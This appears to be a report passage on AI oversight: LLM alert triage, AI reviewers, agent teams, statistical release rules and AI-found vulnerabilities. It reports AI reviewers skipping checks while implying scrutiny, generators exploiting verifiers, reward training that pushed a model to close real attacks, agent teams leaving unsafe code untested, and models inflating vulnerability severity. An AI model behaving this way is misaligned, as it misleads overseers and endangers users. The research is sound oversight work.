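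Using the same model and the same 1,247 alerts as the other approaches, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others. Since 18.0% of the alerts were attacks, few of the extra escalations were false alarms. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, roughly the same as Chain-of-Verification.

However, the independent review does not explain the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. It never caught an attack that the Strategist had missed, and with GPT-4.1 it never ordered a second round.

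The improvement in recall must therefore have come from the Strategist's investigation. AIDA averaged 4.79 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. It got an empty search result in only ten of the 225 attack investigations, while each of the other approaches got one in at least 97. The Strategist treats an empty result as inconclusive unless it establishes a harmless explanation. Tsegai and colleagues had also calibrated AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario, which may have helped.

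They tested the contribution of each agent on a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks. Their precision and recall figures correspond to these counts:

| Agents used | Attacks missed | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. Removing the Judge from the full system raised false alarms from one to nine, which was the only statistically clear difference. In this test, a separate judge made escalations more trustworthy but did not reduce missed attacks.

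### A narrow set of attacks

Of the 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH, 220 came from two rules that react to web-server errors, and no harmless alerts came from either rule. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 220 attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody could have known that without the labels, and on another network ordinary faults might trigger the same rules. But because these alerts make up most of the attack alerts, the headline result mainly concerns one kind of activity, an attacker scanning a website for weak points. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts of other kinds.

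Tsegai and colleagues also tried AIDA on a second scenario from the same data collection, with more varied attacks. Of the 337 alerts, 20 were attacks, and AIDA missed one. In that case, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs and found nothing but the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge reviewed its reasoning independently but relied on its search, and both agreed with its conclusion.

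The design also needs a capable model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, matched GPT-4.1's scores on the 300-alert subset, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of the 54 attacks. Extra rounds made Llama worse, correcting 18 of its wrong decisions but changing 33 correct ones to wrong.

### Limiting what a model may close

AIDA's Judge is a language model. An organisation can instead set a fixed policy in advance for which alerts a model may close. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its systems. The simulation produced 35 kinds of log and 26 types of attack. Detection software combined weak signals about each person, device or program into a risk score between 0 and 1, and raised an alert when the score was high enough. A language model then read each alert,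 along with up to 25 of the events behind it, and could close the alert.

One attack can set off several alerts, so Canale counted a detected attack as lost only if the model closed every alert about it. In a two-day run, the detection software found 39 of 73 attacks before the model processed any alerts.

| Who closes alerts | False positives per day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
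| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with limits on closing | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |

Without limits, the models removed about 90% of the false positives, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. An analyst would have had a much shorter queue and no sign that these attacks were missing. The limits in the last row let the model close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the risk score was below 0.9. With these limits, about a third of the lost attacks stayed in the queue.

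Canale then built a complete system around a stricter policy. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts, as do certain rare and severe signals. The model receives only the remaining alerts and can close one only if its confidence is at least 0.9. The detection stage now uses rules tuned to the company's normal activity and spreads risk between connected accounts, machines and programs, so one attack more often raises several alerts.

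Over three two-day runs, this system detected 127 of 209 attacks. The policy sent 102 of those 127 to analysts regardless of the model's output, and the other 25 depended on that output. Gemini 4 kept all 25 and reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

The policy's limits on closing alerts helped less than having better alerts and more than one per attack. Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts that showed signs of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. In one run, Gemini 4 kept 37% of the attacks with the earlier detection stage and 67% with the new one, at the same number of false positives. Over all three runs, the limits kept four attacks from being missed and added 2.5 false positives a day.

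The results were weaker on material that Canale had not used in designing the system. In three new runs, the system kept 57% of all attacks, and Gemini 4 missed 4 of the 23 that depended on its verdict. On attack types held out when the rules were tuned, the system detected 14 of 81 cases, or 17%, compared with 88% for familiar types. The detection rules were mainly at fault there, and better triage can't fix this because the model only reviews alerts that the rules raise.

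A confidence limit also assumes that a model's stated confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Canale trained a small model to do the triage, and it gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, so the limit had no effect. After one round of training, the model missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict.

Further training with rewards made this model more willing to close attacks it had not met before. In a separate test on unfamiliar attack types, it had wrongly closed 36% of the attack alerts. After reward-based training the figure was between 43% and 86% in six training runs. The reward scheme may explain this. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point and closing an attack cost 1 point, while sending an alert to review earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, the average rewards are:

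closing = (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

sending to review = 0.5p

The model gained more by closing an alert whenever p, the chance that the alert was real, was below 0.4. Canale offers this as a hypothesis because the experiments could not test it directly.

All these figures come from a simulation with unusually complete logs and about 49 attacks a day on 200 people. The detection systems did much worse on real sign-in logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include a known exercise by simulated attackers. The systems found the attackers only once while staying within 100 false positives a day. Attackers may mislead the model further if they can write text into the logs it reads.

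### How hard an AI reviewer looks

Triage does not show whether a reviewer fails because it misjudges the evidence or because it never looks at it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) separates the two with an experiment on financial statements. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. The figures came from company filings published after the models' training, so the models could not have memorised them. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some drafts and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review them. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's statement at a time, and nine lookups covered everything.

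The instructions counted each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as a loss of 600 minutes. A full check therefore counted as a loss of 27 minutes, and it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts (27 ÷ 600) contained an error.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. It checked every line at error rates of 10% and above, and at 2% it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. It hardly ever chose a partial check, though a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors in another part of the experiment.

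Lijo then planted errors in 30% of the drafts but told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew the true rate, none did. The reviewer's reasoning was correct for the rate it was given, because skipping the check would have been cheaper at an error rate of 3%.

Whenever the AI reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so all the errors that got through came from reviews in which it had not looked at such a line.

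Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but it made little difference, and wrong figures remained in 17.5% of the briefs. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified but then checked nothing. Anyone who read those comments without seeing the lookup count could easily have assumed that the model had checked.

The experiment used one reviewer model, explicit costs and planted errors, so it doesn't establish how often reviewers skip checks elsewhere. Haiku made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. When Sonnet reviewed 20 unaltered drafts without information about their reliability, it checked every line and had nothing to correct. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and neither method left errors in the final briefs.

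### Teams in which nobody tests the whole

Adding agents does not guarantee more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine built from the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the teams, a manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different agent.

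The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with the other two models.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams using Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Each agent tended to work only on its own part, so the whole program could go untested. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Adjusting statistically for those three behaviours shrank the difference to 4 points.

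Srinivasan and colleagues tried three kinds of review within the teams, using dedicated reviewers, agents reviewing one another, and review by the manager. They then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None consistently brought the teams back to the level of a single agent.

The most reliable remedy combined two changes. The manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, and one agent became responsible for the finished program's safety, with authority to change any part of the program. This agent restored the testing that had lapsed. The document did not increase testing, but it appears to have made the agents more cautious in their individual decisions.

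The second task was a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. The same combination was again the most reliable, but it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. Missing tests explained less of the difference than on the first task, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models instead of the largest. A model's results on one task were therefore a poor guide to how a team of its agents would behave on another. All five models came from Anthropic, so teams built from other companies' models may behave differently.

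## When can an AI decision be released without human review?

Automated checks miss some errors, so an organisation that reviews only some outputs needs a rule for choosing which to release without review. Usually, the system acts on its answer if a score meets a threshold and otherwise escalates the case to a person. Statisticians call this selective prediction. For example, Canale's policy lets a model close an alert only if its stated confidence is 0.9 or more.

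Two rates describe how such a rule performs. The automation rate is the share of all tasks that the system completes without review, and the released error rate is the share of released answers that are wrong. If a system releases 400 of 1,000 answers and 8 of them are wrong, its automation rate is 40% and its released error rate is 2%. A stricter threshold releases fewer answers and usually lowers the released error rate.

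The right threshold depends on what an error costs. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a condition for a single item, such as a figure on an invoice. Review is worthwhile on average when

q < 1 − r − c ÷ L

where q is the probability that the system's answer is right, r is the probability that the answer is still wrong after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. Suppose a review costs $5 and leaves 2% of answers wrong. If an error costs $500, a person should check any answer with less than a 97% chance of being right. If an error costs $50, the cut-off is 88%. A single threshold for every field in a document is therefore likely to be too strict for some fields and too lax for others.

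A model's stated confidence is often not the true probability that the formula requires. A threshold that worked on old cases may also fail on new ones, as it did in 3 of the 20 configurations in which Ahuja asked for citations and confidence. An organisation therefore needs evidence about the answers that its rule would release.

### Testing a release rule before use

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, developed a method for collecting this evidence. It applies to systems in which one model, the generator, proposes an answer and another, the verifier, gives it a score from 0 to 1 with feedback. If the score is below the threshold, the generator tries again. The method has six steps:

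1. The organisation lists its candidate rules. Each rule combines a threshold with a limit on attempts, so three thresholds and limits of one to ten attempts make 30 rules.
2. It runs the system on pilot tasks. Each task gets one of the thresholds at random, and the system works until an answer reaches that threshold or the attempts run out.
3. An expert grades every answer that reached the threshold as right or wrong. The pilot ends after a number of grades fixed in advance.
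4. For each rule, an exact binomial test gives the probability of seeing so few errors if the rule's true error rate were at the limit. A very small probability is evidence that the true rate is lower.
5. A correction makes the test stricter to allow for the number of rules.
6. The organisation adopts the approved rule that released the largest share of its pilot tasks. If no rule passes, people handle every task.

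One grade can count towards several rules. If the first answer to reach a threshold comes on the third attempt, every rule with that threshold and a limit of at least three attempts would have released it. The grade cannot be reused for another threshold, because a different answer might have been the first to reach it.

The organisation does not have to know how either model works or assume that the verifier's scores are accurate. Successive attempts at a task can depend on one another, but the pilot tasks must be independent. Cho and Sun prove that the adopted rule then keeps its error rate within the limit with the chosen level of confidence.

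### Why stricter scores and more attempts can backfire

Raising the threshold never increases the automation rate, and allowing more attempts never reduces it. The error rate can rise or fall, because changing the threshold can change which answer the system releases. Cho and Sun show this with an artificial example of three tasks, in which the first and third attempts at each task are right and the second is wrong. The verifier's scores rise with each attempt, but they start rising later for some tasks than for others.

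| Threshold | Task 1 releases | Task 2 releases | Task 3 releases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | First attempt, right | Second attempt, wrong | Third attempt, right | 1 in 3 |
| 0.50 | Second attempt, wrong | Second attempt, wrong | Third attempt, right | 2 in 3 |
| 0.75 | Third attempt, right | Third attempt, right | Third attempt, right | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50 makes the system discard a correct first answer to task 1 and release a wrong second one. Raising the limit on attempts can also increase the error rate. At the 0.25 threshold, the rate is zero with a limit of one attempt, 1/2 with two and 1/3 with three.

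The same thing happened with real models on 1,476 difficult questions about financial reports. At a threshold of 0.90, allowing a second attempt roughly doubled the automation rate, from 31.71% to 62.87%, and raised the error rate from 13.46% to 14.44%. At a threshold of 1.00, the error rate was 6.25% with one attempt (2 errors in 32 answers) and 1.48% with ten. The one-attempt sample is small, but the later attempts were reliable, with 2 errors in 238 answers.

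Extra attempts are risky because the generator learns from the verifier's feedback. In *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026) point out that a generator can start producing answers that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. A verifier that is reliable on single answers may then accept more and more wrong ones. Cho and Sun's test accounts for this because experts grade the answers the whole process produces.

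### How many graded answers the test needs

Suppose an organisation has one candidate rule and wants to show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of released answers are wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 5%, the chance of finding no error in n graded answers would be 0.95ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5% at n = 59, where it is 4.85%, so the organisation needs to grade 59 answers and find no errors.

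With 20 rules, testing each at this level would be too lenient. If all 20 had an error rate of exactly 5% and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 64%. Cho and Sun use Holm's method, which divides the permitted 5% risk among the rules. With equal weights, the first rule must pass at 0.25%, which takes 117 grades with no error. The remaining 19 rules then share the risk, so the next needs 116. Errors in the sample raise these numbers:

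| Errors found | Grades needed for a single rule | Grades needed for the first approval among 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 117 |
| 1 | 93 | 161 |
| 2 | 124 | 199 |

These are grades of answers that the rule in question would release, so the whole pilot may need many more.

In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured what happens without such a correction. They used 2,326 answers to competition mathematics problems and 23 release rules, which relied on checks such as whether a fresh attempt gave the same answer. In each of 15 trials, they split the answers differently, chose a rule using one part and measured its error rate on the other. With an error limit of 0.5%, a rule passed the uncorrected test in all 15 trials, but some of those rules exceeded the limit on the second part. A rule passed the corrected test in only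 five trials, and none of those five rules exceeded the limit.

A stricter limit also takes more grades. Lonkar calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 grades with no error.

Because real systems make some errors, the number of grades needed depends mostly on how far the true error rate is below the limit. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated the sample needed for an 80% chance of passing a 10% error limit. If the true rate is 5%, one group of cases needs 179 released answers. Separate guarantees for 50 groups, such as different document types, need 450 answers per group at a true rate of 5% and 13,407 per group at 9%. Cho and Sun found the same pattern in simulations. The number of grades needed to reach 90% automation rose from 600 at a true error rate of 5% to 16,300 at 9%. They also proved that no method can avoid this steep growth,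 even by choosing more cleverly which answers to grade.

### Automating answers about financial reports

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions from MultiHiertt, a benchmark of financial reports with text and several tables. A typical question is how much a division's service sales grew in the year when its product sales were highest. GPT-5.4 mini generated the answers and GPT-6 Luna, a stronger model, verified them. Accuracy rose from 53.60% on the first attempt to 78.31% on the second and 88.65% on the tenth. Releasing all the answers from the tenth attempt would therefore have exceeded the 5% error limit.

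Each candidate rule combined a threshold of 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00 with up to ten attempts. Cho and Sun drew pilot questions at random 30 times for each number of grades and tested the adopted rules on 1,000 other questions. They required 90% confidence. For comparison, they tried simple rules that used no grades and released an answer after several high scores in a row.

| Rule | Tasks automated | Errors among released answers |
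|---|---|---|
| Tested, 1,000 grades | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| Tested, 2,000 grades | 11.45% | 1.19% |
| Tested, 3,000 grades | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Tested, 5,000 grades | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Three scores of at least 0.90 in a row | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores of at least 0.95 in a row | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Three scores of 1.00 in a row | 1.30% | 0.00% |

All four simple rules with thresholds of 0.90 or 0.95 exceeded the 5% limit. The two rules that required perfect scores stayed within the limit but automated at most 1.30% of tasks.

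The rise from 2.50% to 24.17% is an average over the 30 pilots, and a single organisation would not see its automation grow so smoothly. One rule, with a threshold of 1.00 and ten attempts, accounts for nearly all of both figures. It automated 25% of the test questions when adopted. With 1,000 grades, the method adopted it in 3 of the 30 pilots and sent every question to a person in the other 27. With 5,000 grades, it adopted the rule in 29. The extra grades made approval more likely without improving the system.

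Most grades did not help to test this rule. Cho and Sun give extra weight to rules with the full number of attempts, so this one needed 88 grades with no error, or 128 with one, to be the first approved. But the two lower thresholds let through far more answers, and grading the additional ones took most of the experts' time. Judging by the test questions, at most about 130 of every 1,000 grades would have been for answers that scored 1.00.

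An organisation that had guessed this rule would have automated the same 25% without grading anything, but it would have had no evidence that the rule was safe. The similar-looking rules in the table show how easily it could have guessed wrong. Even the 1.20% error rate is an estimate based on three wrong answers out of about 250 released, so the true rate could be around 3%.

Collecting the evidence takes a lot of time. If grading an answer takes as long as producing one, the time spent on 5,000 grades is recovered only after about 20,000 more questions. On harder questions, it might never be recovered. In a separate test on only the harder questions, the same rule had an error rate of 1.48% in the calibration data, but 800 grades were never enough to approve any rule at the 5% limit. With a 10% limit, the method adopted this rule in 22 of 30 pilots.

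### When the guarantee no longer holds

The guarantee depends on future tasks resembling those in the pilot. Cho and Sun drew their pilot and test questions from the same benchmark, so they did not test what happens when the work changes.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested this with two small open-weight models that chose from lists of options, for example to identify what a bank customer wanted. They set thresholds with a similar statistical test and a 10% error limit, then tried them on nine kinds of changed task with three trained versions of each model. When the score was the probability of the model's top option, the smaller model exceeded the limit in 15 of 27 tests and the larger one in 5. A score that also used other signals, such as the number of options, reduced these counts to 5 and 3. On two of the unfamiliar tasks, even the most confident 5% of the smaller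 model's decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so no threshold could have made many of those decisions safe to release.

Pilot tasks must also be independent of one another. In the mathematics study, five models answered the same 500 problems, and answers to the same problem tended to be right or wrong together. When Lee and colleagues counted each problem only once, the upper bounds on the error rate rose. Lonkar gives the same warning about invoices that share a supplier's template. A system that can read one can probably read them all, so 59 correctly read invoices from one supplier are much weaker evidence than 59 from different suppliers.

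The experts' grades must also be right. If graders miss one error in five, a rule that appears to have a 5% error rate really has one of 6.25%. In the financial case study, Cho and Sun used the benchmark's answer key and an improved grading program instead of a panel of experts. They then had an AI model check the results against the reports, and a researcher settled the unclear cases. This review changed the grades of more than half of the 84,950 answers, nearly all from wrong to right. Cho and Sun also removed 377 questions whose correct answers they could not establish, although an organisation would receive such questions in practice.

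The limit applies to released answers as a whole, so a rule that is safe on average may still be unsafe for one category of case, as Priye and colleagues note. Lonkar recommends separate limits for critical items such as amounts, minus signs and account identifiers, so that many correct descriptions don't offset a few wrong payments in the average.

A limit on released errors is also not enough on its own for security alerts. Because real attacks are rare, a system that closed every alert would pass a 5% limit. An alert system also needs a test of recall on known attacks.

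### Sampling decisions after release

Once people stop reviewing released answers, they no longer see the errors. Lonkar therefore recommends regular audits in which people label a sample of cases, including ones the system handled alone. Changes in the mix of documents, scan quality or the number of unfamiliar templates can show that an audit is due, but not whether accuracy has fallen. Lonkar has not tested these measures and leaves the alert thresholds and response times to each organisation.

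Priye and colleagues' experiments on systems that sort users' requests support the need for fresh labels. When requests that fit none of the available categories rose to 30% of traffic, the share of released answers that were right fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old data for the new mix raised that share to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. In another experiment, the requests looked the same but some of the correct answers had changed, so reweighting could not help. Fresh labels could help, but the system then released about half as many answers. Monitoring was slow to detect such changes. With 2,000 checks, it detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time.

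Sampling is especially important for dismissed cases, such as the closed alerts that Sophos samples, because nobody would otherwise look at them. A purely random sample would contain very few missed attacks. If one alert in 1,000 is an attack, even Lonkar's 2,995 correct decisions in a row would be barely enough to rule out a system that closes every alert.

An organisation can instead sample more heavily from rare, serious categories, which Lonkar recommends provided that the final estimate corrects for the uneven sampling. Without that correction, a category that makes up 1% of cases but half of the sample would have half the weight in the overall error rate.

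### Testing again after an update

Cho and Sun's guarantee applies to a fixed generator, verifier and way of running them. If a supplier replaces either model, the old grades are for answers from a system no longer in use.

Lonkar recommends qualifying the system again after any change to the model, the prompt, document preparation, the validation rules or the threshold. The organisation would start by running the new version in "shadow mode", where its outputs affect no decisions. It would then use the version with human review and automate low-risk items first. It would also keep the last approved version so it could switch back. If no threshold passes the new test, Lonkar says the organisation must not relax the limit after seeing the errors.

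Saeed and colleagues tested a procedure of this kind on models they retrained for new tasks. They kept an update only if it gave significantly more correct answers on examples held back from training and lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy on earlier tasks. They then used other held-back examples to set a new threshold, because an update that improves accuracy can still change what a given score means.

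The procedure made the smaller model more accurate than five other retraining methods did. The larger model ended up 0.4 to 1.4 points behind the alternatives, partly because the test rejected useful updates. Saeed and colleagues also checked the new thresholds on the original tasks, using one training run of each model. The larger model released 85.7% of its answers, of which 4.7% were wrong. The smaller one released 64.5%, of which 11.6% were wrong, slightly over the 10% limit. That is about 30 errors in 258 released answers, so the excess could be due to chance, but a newly tested threshold still needs auditing in use.

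## How many of the software vulnerabilities reported by AI are real?

AI systems now search source code for vulnerabilities. People have to check the results, because false reports waste software maintainers' time and real ones that nobody reads leave users exposed. A reviewer can often test a report by running the program, but still has to judge whether the fault affects security, and how seriously.

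### From a suspected flaw to a fix

The usual check has five steps:

1. A reviewer reproduces the problem by making the software misbehave as the report describes.
2. The reviewer decides whether it is a security problem. Many bugs cause a crash or a wrong result without giving an attacker anything useful.
3. The reviewer rates the severity as low, medium, high or critical, depending on how much harm an attacker could do and how hard the attack would be.
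4. The reviewer looks for an existing fix and sends a report to the maintainers, the people responsible for the software.
5. The maintainers decide whether they agree. If they do, they write a fix and release it. They may also publish an advisory, often with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue.

Reported vulnerabilities are easiest to confirm when they are memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not touch. Standard tools detect this while the program runs. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, concentrated on such flaws partly for this reason. When they sent 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the makers of the Firefox browser, all 112 proved real. A mistake in a program's permission rules is harder to confirm, because the program may run normally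 while letting the wrong person do something, and only someone who knows the intended rules can recognise the fault.

### What Anthropic's 94.2% measures

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses them to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Six outside security firms carry out the first four steps on some of the findings. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, most recently for November 2, 2026:

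| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, which is the precision for that group. This measure is generous because, according to the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings. "Won't fix" findings are real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to address, for example because they don't consider that kind of attack a threat to their software. A firm can also confirm a finding by mistake. Anthropic therefore regards the number of patches as a more reliable measure of impact,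 although patches take time.

The 629 patches cover 12% of the reported flaws, but the other 88% were not necessarily false. Some reports are recent, some maintainers are slow to respond, and Anthropic said in May that it was probably missing fixes released without a public advisory.

Nearly two thirds of the reports, 3,225 of 5,087, went to maintainers without the outside check. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic warns that these unchecked reports may include false positives, so the 94.2% figure does not apply to most of the reports maintainers received.

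In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) questioned an earlier version of the rate, 91.4%. About five months into the project, he found 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones in Anthropic's public ledger. However, Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when an edit creates a new entry, so a withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean a false alarm. Garrity also found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, so those findings were correct but came too late to help.

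### The candidates nobody outside has reviewed

No outside firm has reviewed the other 31,590 candidates. If 94.2% of them were real flaws, the total would be about 29,800. This estimate assumes that the reviewed findings are representative of all the candidates, but Anthropic did not choose them at random. It gives priority to those that look most severe.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, as of May, Mythos Preview had rated 27% of its 23,019 candidates high or critical, but such candidates made up about nine in ten of those reviewed. The reviewed group therefore provides little evidence about candidates rated medium or low, which were most of the total.

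The published totals don't show whether severe findings are real more often, perhaps because they come with better evidence, or less often, perhaps because the model exaggerates. If only half of the unreviewed candidates were real, 57% of all 37,966 would be real, even though the firms confirmed 94.2% of the ones they reviewed.

Echo, a software supply-chain company, made the same objection to the May figures, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Bruce Schneier and David Lie had raised it in April in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security. They pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether the published successes were typical without knowing the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output. They also noted that similar models that found nearly every real bug in tests also reported plausible flaws in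 correct code.

### How severe the real flaws are

A flaw can be real and still matter much less than the model's rating suggests. Echo took 27 flaws with CVE numbers and compared Mythos Preview's ratings with those from maintainers and independent scorers. Help Net Security gives the results:

| Severity | Mythos Preview | Maintainers and independent scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
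| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Mythos Preview overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 flaws and understated that of one. Only one of its eight "Critical" ratings held.

One of the other seven concerned Temporal Server, a program that runs automated workflows and keeps different users' workflows separate. Mythos Preview found that a user in one area could interfere with workflows in another, and rated the flaw critical. Temporal's maintainers gave it a low score of 2.3 out of 10.

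The maintainers considered what an attacker would need. According to OSV's *Cross Namespace Access via Batch Operation* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the attacker must already have an account with write access on the same group of servers and must know or guess the identifiers of the victim's workflows. A copy of the public record, ocve.arawa.fr's *Cross Namespace Access via Batch Operation* (2026), adds that the server must be set up to give its internal components access across areas. The source code can show a missing check, but not how organisations set up their servers or what an outsider is likely to know.

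When Anthropic prepared its report, no one had reproduced the flaw by running the software. Anthropic's own record of the finding, *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal*, lists it as found by reading the code and shows no rating from an outside firm.

In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports, agreeing exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them and coming within one level of it in 98%. Exact agreement was much lower in Echo's comparison, at 13 of 27, or 48%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since that result in a random sample would be consistent with a true rate between about 29% and 68%.

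The two samples contained different kinds of flaws. Carlini and colleagues sent contractors the bugs that looked most severe, and the flaws they describe are mainly memory-safety problems. Echo used flaws that already had published CVE records, including permission problems such as Temporal's.

Different people also set the comparison ratings. Contractors checked reports for Anthropic before maintainers saw them, whereas many of Echo's ratings came from maintainers, who know how people use their software. The severity rating can depend heavily on who sets it. For example, Mythos Preview rated a flaw in MinIO, a data-storage program, as critical and an outside firm rated it as high, but MinIO settled on medium because an attacker would already need a powerful credential and could only read data.

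Ratings also fell when the outside firms reviewed more findings, so strict maintainers are not the whole explanation. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. Anthropic reports that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating. The reviewers' severity ratings therefore matched the model's exactly for at most 69% of the real flaws, compared with 89% in the first 198 reports.

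Garrity found a similar gap in the ledger. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. A security team that handled findings in order of Claude's ratings would spend some of its first hours on minor flaws.

### Five "confirmed" flaws in curl

The maintainers of curl, which programs use to transfer data over the internet, have published unusually detailed accounts of what happened to the AI-written reports they received. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Daniel Stenberg (2026), who founded the project and still leads it, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion.

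From April 2019 to January 31, 2026, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. People had been using AI to report flaws that did not exist. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) called the closure "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

Stenberg had already tried other remedies, according to LWN, a news site that covers open-source software. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Bans did not work well because banned people could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat, but the reports kept coming. Stenberg blamed the people more than the technology, since AI had made it easy to submit a report in the hope of a reward.

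Even then, careful users of AI were sending useful findings. In 2025, Joshua Rogers gave the curl project a long list of possible problems found with his AI-assisted tools. Willison, in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, counted 49 completed code changes that credited the list.

In May 2026, Stenberg received the results of a Mythos Preview scan of curl's code, about 178,000 lines. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three were false positives that described shortcomings already explained in the documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among those.

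Curl's rate of one in five is far below 94.2%, but curl is an unusual test. Developers have examined its code for decades, and other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Precision falls when there are fewer real flaws left to find. The curl team may also have applied a stricter definition. An outside firm could have confirmed some of the documented shortcomings as real and marked them "won't fix", in which case Anthropic would have counted them as true positives.

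A larger set of reports arrived on November 5, when Anthropic's new scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers decided:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's reports, 11% identified a vulnerability and 91% identified something to fix. The one report that was completely wrong had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

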